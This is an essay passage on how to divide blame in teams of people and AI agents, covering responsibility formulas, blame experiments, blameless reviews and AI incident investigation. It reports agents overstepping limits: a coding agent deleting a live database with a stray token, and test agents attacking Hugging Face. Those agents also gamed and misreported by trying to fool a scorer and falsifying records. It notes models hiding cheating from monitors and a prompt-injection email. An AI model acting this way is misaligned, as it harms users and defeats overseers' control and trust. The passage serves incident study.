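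This formula takes everyone else's conduct as given, so it allows the familiar defence that "someone else would have done it anyway", which Thompson rejects. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen by a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the formula assigns each of them almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead measure how easily the whole group could have coordinated, then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame. Fishermen with no common language get little blame, while those who could easily have agreed on fines get a lot.

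None of these formulas can determine who had a duty to act. Perhaps a hundred other employees could have opened the refund program, noticed the wrong rule and stopped the release. On causal grounds alone, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would divide the loss among 104 members. The insurer leaves them out because checking the program was not their job. It therefore has to decide who had which duties before it calculates anything, and a vague handover will make the result unreliable even with an exact formula.

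Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that nobody should get more blame because the evidence about their conduct is incomplete. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The principle conflicts with the decision against both hunters in *Summers v. Tice*. It is also much more appropriate for the staff engineer than for the contracting firm, because the firm chose how long to keep its logs. In simulations, methods that assigned more total blame also tended to be less robust to uncertainty about what members had done, so an insurer with poor records should be wary of a formula that always divides the full $120,000.

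### Can blame become impossible to divide?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some teams of people and AI agents, no acceptable division exists. They require any division of responsibility to meet four axioms:

- Attributability: a member can have a share only if its act changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given the member's act and what it knew.
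- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns teams with a feedback loop between people and AI agents. For example, a subagent writes code, an engineer comments on it, and the orchestrator passes the comments back to the subagent. They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest product in the loop is *a*, and the number of members in the smallest loop is *n*.

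They argue that, for some outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − a. Under the foreseeability bound, the members together can then bear at most n(1 − a). Attributability prevents anyone outside the loop from taking the rest. Completeness needs the total to reach 1, which is impossible if

a > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three members, the threshold for a is two thirds. If a is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.9, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

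The refund job had no loop, because neither engineer sent anything back. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, responsibility can always be divided in a team without loops, however autonomous its AI agents are. A conscientious engineer who returned the code for correction would have created a loop and might have pushed the team past the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest avoiding small loops by not letting AI agents adapt to a reviewer's responses in the same round. This is odd advice, since sending work back is a large part of reviewing it. They could reply that a good reviewer would also reduce the AI agents' autonomy.

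The foreseeability bound has a more basic problem. Suppose a driver takes a bend too fast, knowing there is a 1 percent chance of hitting a parked car, and hits one. The driver acted alone, so completeness requires a share of 1, but the foreseeability bound allows at most 0.01. The axioms therefore conflict even for one person with no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that acceptable divisions exist below their threshold, but they assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is often false for unlikely accidents. The bound treats the probability of a harm as a limit on how much of it someone should answer for, and I see no good reason to accept that.

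The proof also has a gap. Its conclusion that the members of a loop must give the outcome a low probability rests on the claim that they can learn little about what an autonomous AI agent will do. But people can expect a common outcome without knowing anything about the particular agent. If nine in ten programs written this way had a wrong rule, everyone on the team could expect one with 90 percent probability. The appendix includes this baseline probability in an intermediate step, but the final bound leaves it out.

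The model also fits changing teams badly, because Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the interaction graph, the map of who influences whom, stays fixed within each period they analyse. The refund orchestrator changed that map every time it started a subagent. If an engineer comments in the morning and a new subagent revises the code in the afternoon, an analyst who studies the whole day may find a loop, while one who treats each half-day separately will not. The theorem could then lead to different conclusions about the same conduct. Tibebu and Shemtaga leave changing graphs to future work. They also tested 3,000 simulated teams, but acknowledge that this checks only whether their calculations are consistent, not whether the model fits real teams.

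Courts can make someone pay even when no division of blame satisfies the axioms. Vicarious liability violates the foreseeability bound, because an employer owes full damages for an employee's careless act, however unlikely that act seemed. It usually satisfies attributability, since the employer put the employee to work, although the claimant need not prove that this raised the risk. Under joint and several liability, shares need not add up to 1, because each wrongdoer can owe the full damages.

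One way around the theorem that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe is to name a human overseer who takes a share of the blame despite having had no effect on the outcome. This gives up both attributability and the foreseeability bound, and it could easily make the overseer a moral crumple zone. Making the firm pay is fairer, but their model includes only people and AI agents, not firms.

### Can the team itself be to blame?

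Thompson accepted that the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults, and some philosophers would assign the remainder to the group. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper (1968), who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and does not divide neatly among them. If Cooper is right, a formula that always divides all of the blame among individuals may give them shares that do not exist.

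A temporary team is a difficult case because it barely counts as a group. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible if any reasonable person would have seen what the situation required. Passengers who watch one person attack another in a subway car can be to blame for failing to act if together they could have stopped it. When the right action is less obvious, strangers can still be to blame for failing to organise themselves to decide what to do. Held's argument would apply to the refund team if several members had noticed that nobody was checking the contracts and each had kept quiet, but not if nobody had noticed.

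Peter French, writing from 1979 onwards, gave more weight to structure. A crowd is just the people in it, but a corporation has an organisation chart and rules for making decisions, and it remains the same corporation when its staff change. French concluded that a corporation can have its own intentions and can properly be blamed. The insurer easily meets this standard. The refund team also had a structure, with an orchestrator dividing the work and a sign-off before release, but it would not have remained the same team if its members had been replaced.

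In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether a group faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does. They also explain how a group's decision can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three reviewers agree to release a program only if its rule is right and its test is adequate. The first accepts both, the second only the rule, and the third only the test. A majority accepts each, so the group releases the program, although two of the three reviewers would have refused. Blaming those two for wanting the release would be wrong, but the group still made a bad decision through a procedure that someone chose.

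Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, offer a stricter test for groups that fail at a task. A team must account for the failure if someone gave it the task, it was able to do the task at some point afterwards, and it did not do it. They look for the smallest team that meets these conditions. The six subagents might not meet them, because nobody had given them the customers' contracts and they may have had no way to get the rule right. A team that included the product manager could have obtained the contracts.

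I think a temporary team can deserve blame while it exists, but by day 90 blaming it achieves little, because it has no money, cannot apologise, and will not do another job. The insurer still exists, and it decided how the team would work. Blaming the insurer for that decision does not excuse a careless member, whose carelessness is a separate fault.

### How people assign blame

People judging a failure seem to consider how many other things would have had to change. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which a modified version of Chockler and Halpern's model better predicted how people blamed members of a group than a simple counterfactual test did. But people also care whether a member is human.

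*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. In some versions the team was a person and an AI system, and in others it was two people. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

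Participants gave the person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. In the first study, where participants imagined themselves in the team, they assigned themselves 47.8 points when working with AI and 40.8 when working with a colleague, a gap of 7 points. In the later studies the gap ranged from 9 to about 13 points. The paper also gives the largest gap as 14, but its other figures imply 13. The effect appeared for both serious and minor harm, and whether people were judging themselves or someone else. It seems to come partly from a belief that AI systems have less freedom to choose. Differences in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points in the second study, while beliefs about the AI system's mental abilities explained none of the effect in the fourth.

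A single scale exaggerates the conflict between the two members, because every point taken from the AI system goes to the person. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything has to blame the human, even if the bank's managers deserve most of it. In the first study, participants working with AI still gave it slightly more than half the responsibility. All the stories were about bank loans, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. Even so, the pattern is worrying for the staff engineer, who could get extra blame just for working alongside AI agents.

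In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys that ended too late. A person and an AI system shared the driving, and the person decided who would drive the rest of the way. Participants rated the responsibility of the person and the AI system on separate scales. They held the person more responsible overall, especially when the person's decision was wrong given what the person knew.

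Participants also seemed to judge the person and the AI system by different standards. Blame for the AI system closely followed how long it had driven. Average blame for the person was easier to predict from whether a different decision had been likely and would have helped than from driving time. If people judged the refund team this way, they would blame the subagents according to how much code they wrote, and the staff engineer for not refusing the code. But participants varied a lot, and for 21 of the 50, driving time best predicted their blame for the person too.

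*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found the opposite in some cases. In its main story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI system an average of 78 and the user 45. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the averages were 47 for the AI system and 87 for the user. Letting the AI system choose the goal as well as the method made little difference compared with the main story.

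So people may blame an AI agent more when they know that it chose the harmful method, and blame the human teammate more when the story leaves the fault unclear. This would reconcile the two papers, but nobody has tested it directly on a team like the insurer's. A wrong refund rule is also an honest mistake, unlike a bank robbery. Carro and Lagnado still found a tendency to single out humans. When they swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants gave the person a larger causal role than the AI system had received for the same act. Adding the developer to the story reduced the causal role participants gave the user, but not the AI system's.

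Earlier research is just as mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, a healthcare study that found little difference, and another in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

The way a firm presents its AI agents may also affect who gets blamed. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), people watched a robot with two AI identities, Ping and Pong, make mistakes. In a sorting task, 8 of 12 participants blamed Pong alone when each identity controlled its own part of the robot, and 8 of 12 blamed both when the identities shared control of the whole robot. A second task showed no significant difference, and the groups were very small. But if the effect is real, an insurer could shift blame among its AI agents, or away from itself, by giving one of them a name.

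A manager who has to assign blame could guard against some of this by first judging an account that leaves out who was human and who was software. The account would still need to include what each member knew, could do and had agreed to check. The manager should then rate the blame of each member and of the firm separately, because under a fixed total, less blame for one means more for another.

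## Should a review after an incident name anyone?

The insurer needs the facts before it can divide any blame, and only the contract engineer can explain the 12-minute review. An engineer who expects to lose future work over the answer will probably say as little as possible. For this reason, many software companies hold blameless reviews. After an outage, the people involved describe what they saw, assumed and did, and the company promises not to punish them for what they say.

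John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised blameless reviews in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). He argued that punishing engineers teaches their colleagues to leave out details, so the firm never learns how the failure happened and it happens again. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Reviewers then look for the conditions that made a mistake seem sensible. For the contract engineer, these might include a deadline, a passing test, or a tool that presented 1,400 lines as one change.

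A blameless review still has to record which member did what, or nobody could follow the sequence of events.

### Error, shortcut and recklessness

Suppose the contract engineer never opened the program, knew that nobody else would read it, and approved it to leave early. Few people would promise that engineer immunity. "Just culture", an approach used in aviation and hospitals, keeps most of the protection but withdraws it for recklessness. In David Marx's version for hospitals, a manager consoles someone who made an honest error, coaches someone who took a shortcut without seeing the risk, and disciplines someone who saw a serious risk and ignored it.

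The engineer's 12-minute review could fall into any of these groups. Misreading line 320 is an error. If everyone at the insurer reviewed code at that speed, the engineer had picked up a bad habit that the firm should change. It helps to ask whether other competent engineers would have done the same under the same deadline. If most would have, disciplining one of them will not prevent the next failure.

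The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that somebody has to decide where error ends and recklessness begins, and that this person is often a manager with an interest in the answer. For example, the manager who set a reviewer's deadline may be the one who calls the review reckless.

Other critics think blameless reviews let people off too easily. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that hospitals had used "no blame" to tolerate doctors who repeatedly ignored simple rules such as washing their hands, and they proposed short suspensions. Blameless reviews can also let organisations off. A review that concludes "the process failed" leaves everyone equally guilty or equally excused, which was Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation. To avoid this, the insurer's reviewers should treat the deadline as a manager's decision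 and ask the manager to explain it, just as they would ask the engineer to explain theirs.

### Do people report more, and does it help?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System began collecting reports of such near misses from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines, but it left NASA, which cannot fine anyone, to run the system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting because NASA can keep reporters anonymous and offer them some protection from penalties.

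The before-and-after comparison is clearer in Denmark, which in 2001 made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and largely protected the controllers from punishment. Controllers had filed about 15 reports a year before the change, and they filed 980 in the first year after it. The law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

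Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units found that units with more supportive leaders had higher recorded error rates, apparently because nurses there were more willing to mention mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to judge a team by how many errors it reports. The effect of non-punitive reporting on safety is also hard to measure, because a successful system increases the number of recorded errors. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training improved over the same decades. The evidence that non-punitive reporting produces more reports is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it prevents accidents consists mostly of individual hazards that one person reported and another fixed.

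Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

### What blamelessness means for software

Blameless reviews are meant to keep people from hiding mistakes for fear of punishment, and that reason partly applies to AI agents, even though an agent has no job or reputation to protect. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that is closer to replacing a faulty part than to dismissing an engineer. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned cheating on its tasks. Under strong enough pressure, the model could learn to hide the cheating instead of giving it up. Developers who want reasoning traces they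 can trust should therefore correct the behaviour without training the model against the text that revealed it.

Withdrawing an AI agent too quickly also destroys evidence, because nobody can rerun the job on it. A firm that needs to stop a dangerous agent can remove its access at once and keep a copy for investigators.

A review that protects people but not software may also blame the AI agent too readily, because the agent will not object and nobody in the room will be embarrassed. Medsker and Virmani warned that blaming the agent would draw attention away from the choices that people made.

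### Three places to look for a cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt aviation's methods for classifying human error so that a review doesn't stop at the AI agent. They sort causes into three groups.

System factors come from how the developer built the AI agent, and they stay the same from job to job. They include the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Even the developer can find them hard to identify. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem in combination.

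Contextual factors are specific to the job. They cover how the user defined the task, which tools the AI agent had, and what information it could reach. Examples include a vague request, a tool with excessive permissions, and a misleading web page.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the AI agent did with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and give the example of an AI agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code, fail to understand that a subscription bills customers repeatedly, choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error-handling code. "Cognitive" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks as people do.

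Each group of factors needs different evidence. Change logs and scaffolding records help with system factors, while the user's request and details of the tools help with contextual ones. The AI agent's written reasoning and actions can help with all three. Without such records, investigators may be unable to tell which of several explanations is right. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults would need different repairs, but it isn't clear from the public notices which one occurred.

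In the refund case, the missing customer contracts were a contextual factor, and the wrong rule may have been an error of understanding. The hurried review has no obvious place in the framework, which focuses on the AI agent and its surroundings. The aviation method that inspired the framework has levels for poor supervision and for the organisation's own practices, and a firm should include both in its incident reviews.

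### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that programmers use for tests. When a login detail did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

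PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. According to Crane, nobody there knew that it could also delete live data. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, agrees with Crane's about the command but differs on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that users could limit a token to a single project and environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make this option obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent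 that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

| Type of factor | What the two accounts suggest | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cursor's safeguards and written rules did not stop the command | The full standing instructions; logs from the safeguards |
| Contextual | A token with far too much power lay in an unrelated file, and Railway's programming interface deleted volumes at once | The record of the token's creation; Railway's logs |
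| Cognitive | The AI agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, and did not ask | Its reasoning from before the command; reruns on a copy |

The contextual factors are the best documented and the easiest to fix. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface did not. Railway has since added the same delay there, which would protect customers from careless people as well as AI agents. It could have done so earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer reported deleting the wrong live volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and nobody treated the report as a warning.

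A former financial regulator used two AI models to draft a mock accident report from public sources (mhsu2112, in *9 seconds*). The report concludes that a person, an automated script or a thief with a stolen laptop could have done the same damage with that token, and that the AI agent made the failure faster and unrelated to anything a person had asked for. This conclusion is probably right, but it could excuse Cursor and Anthropic too quickly. A person who found a stray token while fixing a test system would usually have asked before using it to delete anything.

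Public databases preserve much less. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the loss of all the backups and "significant data loss", which is what Crane believed on the first weekend.

### How much is a confession worth?

Crane asked the AI agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent's statement on the record.

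The agent's admission of fault is weaker evidence than it looks. Courts take a person's confession seriously partly because people rarely admit to things that will hurt them, but an AI agent loses nothing by accepting the blame. Models can also learn from users' ratings to agree with whoever is asking. The agent replied after the event, when the conversation already made clear that something had gone badly wrong. A model can write a plausible explanation from that conversation even if it doesn't match what produced the command.

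Some of the AI agent's confession can be checked. The trace would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, but the call to Railway was not a Git command, so the confession slightly overstates the violation. The agent ignored the rule's purpose but not its wording, which is useful for a firm to know when it rewrites its rules.

Reasoning that an AI agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match what drives the output. *Model Incrimination* treats it as a source of hypotheses. Its investigators read the reasoning for possible motives, then change the AI agent's surroundings to see which motive predicts the behaviour, and they want several independent experiments to agree. For PocketOS, an investigator could rebuild the staging system with dummy data and rerun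 the original job both as it was and with the volume clearly labelled "production". If the label stopped the deletions, that would strongly support the AI agent's account of a wrong guess. If the label made no difference, the account would be wrong or incomplete.

Such tests can also rule out worse explanations for an AI agent's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. But AI agents may tamper with the evidence. METR's *Updates* summarise its October 2026 warning that AI systems have started to cover up misbehaviour, so firms should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive systems.

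### How aviation keeps lawsuits out of the investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it determines probable causes and recommends ways to prevent future accidents. It cannot fine an airline or take away a pilot's licence, but it can subpoena witnesses and evidence under a statute published on GovInfo. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but the board keeps out their lawyers and insurers.

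A federal law, section 1154(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, bars anyone from using any part of the board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. Under the board's regulations, the bar covers its analysis and its finding of probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. Claimants can also collect their own evidence. A family can therefore use a factual report to prove in court that a bolt broke, but has to pay its own expert to explain why. Congress accepted this burden on claimants so that engineers could help the board without their work on its report becoming the other side's case in court.

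NTSB reports usually refer to "the captain" and "the first officer" rather than naming them, but they do name the airline and the aircraft model. The insurer's review could likewise identify people by role, while giving the full names of firms and the exact versions of AI models, since other customers may be running the same ones. In a team of ten, colleagues would know who "the contract engineer" was, but the review would not identify the engineer to the next client.

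The insurer cannot easily get the same legal protection, because no statute shields its internal review. In an American lawsuit, the customers could demand a copy of the review unless a rule such as lawyer-client privilege protected it. The insurer and the contracting firm could agree to pool their logs and not to use the review's conclusions against each other. That agreement would not bind customers or a regulator, so a cautious insurer may put very little in writing.

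### Who should investigate AI incidents?

AI companies now mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may investigate an incident. In July 2026, METR proposed a more systematic approach, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log incidents in which AI agents act against their users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would first establish which models acted, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then ask whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would work. METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests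 publishing the basic facts sooner.

The obvious objection is that the company under review can set the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR researchers the same access to its systems as employees have, and *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this raises questions about independence. OpenAI also set the terms for the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

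Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body to investigate AI incidents. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), they point out that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this. The new body would compel documents and testimony, make companies preserve records, and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a defined trigger, stay within that incident, keep some information confidential, and take priority over other agencies.

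Subpoenas would give investigators access to evidence, but they might still not know how to interpret it. Aviation investigators have decades of research into how metal cracks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A federal body could lend official authority to uncertain conclusions. But methods improve as investigators work on more cases, and investigators who depend on invitations will see only the cases that companies choose to share.

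A second difficulty is deciding which incidents should trigger an investigation. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would count loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That definition might cover a large break-in by AI agents, but it would almost certainly exclude the refund error, and probably the PocketOS incident too. Smaller failures like these will be far more common, and a voluntary, confidential reporting system like NASA's would suit them better than a team of federal investigators.

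### Deadlines for telling the authorities

An investigator can start only after hearing about an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law would have required the insurer to report its $40 overcharge, because the insurer develops no such models and the overcharge is far less serious than the harms the laws address.

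New York's shorter deadline preserves more evidence, but a company may know very little after three days. A sensible reporting system would let companies file a brief notice first and explain the causes later, without treating honest corrections as admissions that the first notice was false.

Even a short reporting deadline does not guarantee that the victim learns of the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The American state laws require a developer to notify state officials, not the owner of the system that its AI agent entered. If the portal kept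 its access logs for only 30 days, as the contracting firm did, Australia would have lost its own record of the break-in before learning of it.

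## What could investigators reconstruct when about 1,200 AI agents were involved?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they all installed software from one shared server. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise discovered that it could leave messages for the others on that server by creating folders and writing the messages in their names.

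In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what followed. They found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

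Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. According to their written reasoning, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to fool this scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scoring included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

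OpenAI ran all of these agents, so the company behind them is known. It is harder to establish which agents did what, which of them set the others to work, and which people could have prevented what happened.

### Names, assignments and a handover

The agents chose their own names. The one that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise. About ten hours later, an agent with the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget arrived and took a similar name. The investigators print that name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed the rest of it. In a handover that no person had arranged, the first agent sent the second a dossier of its findings and unfinished projects.

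The AI agent PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. The investigators picked 30 AI agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through others. Unlike an ordinary orchestrator, it had not started these agents and had no authority over them. Tracing these delegation chains back therefore led to an AI agent rather than to a person who had authorised the work. OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness.

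The investigators could follow the attack itself through several agents. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had login details. The next day an agent called 38148c found working ones exposed on the internet, and early on 11 July it got Hugging Face's server to return data that should have stayed private. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran its own commands on the company's servers and began coordinating the others. An investigator who blamed the best-known coordinator, PHASEONE[big], would have picked the wrong one, because it sent some assignments but did not lead the attack.

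One link in this chain is a guess. Wijk and colleagues think another agent, MARB051, assigned 38148c to find login details, because 38148c wrote that it had to report to MARB051. They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices, so they could not check it.

Assignments explain only some of the participation. An AI classifier labelled 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, marking 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 25 as citing an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check these labels carefully. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it", which is close to the excuse Thompson refused to accept from officials. Another declined to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan.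 Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

Any agent could post under any name, so names identified them only weakly. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had signed 429 messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but it could not connect that agent to a particular run in OpenAI's records. Investigators also mistook the name "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and realised only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

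Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that an AI model ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then. The investigators suspect, but do not know, that an outside process ended these runs. When they arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, they had only records to work from, as the insurer did after its subagents were deleted.

### Matching messages to their senders

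The two main records were a copy of the message board and the agents' transcripts. The copy contained 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files, along with some 63,000 ordinary messages. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning and were often millions of words long.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the senders of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. By then the investigators had submitted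 two versions of their report, both with warnings about incomplete data.

OpenAI then used a simpler rule to select transcripts, supplying those from the two models' ExploitGym runs that week that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact actions that sent them. For six more they found the likely sender but not the action, and for one they found no sender. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts preserved a little over 90 percent of it.

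"Well over" slightly overstates the result, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5 percent. The sample also came only from the main board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. But the test takes little work, and other firms should copy it. Before relying on its traces, the insurer could pick 50 changes to the refund program at random and check whether it can match each one to the member that made it.

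Reconstructing the order of events took more work, because the transcripts gave a start and an end but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to cluster.

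That is accurate enough to show that 38148c made its discovery before other agents rushed to join the attack. It is less reliable for deciding which agent had an idea first. At least three agents seem to have falsified their own records before the agent whose technique spread to the rest did, but the investigators concede that the estimated times could be wrong.

### Lost activity and false entries

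The computers that ran the agents sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the agent's memory and transcript. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent wrote that it could see messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Those messages were still on the board although the transcript no longer included them, which is a good reason to store messages separately from their senders' traces. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons.

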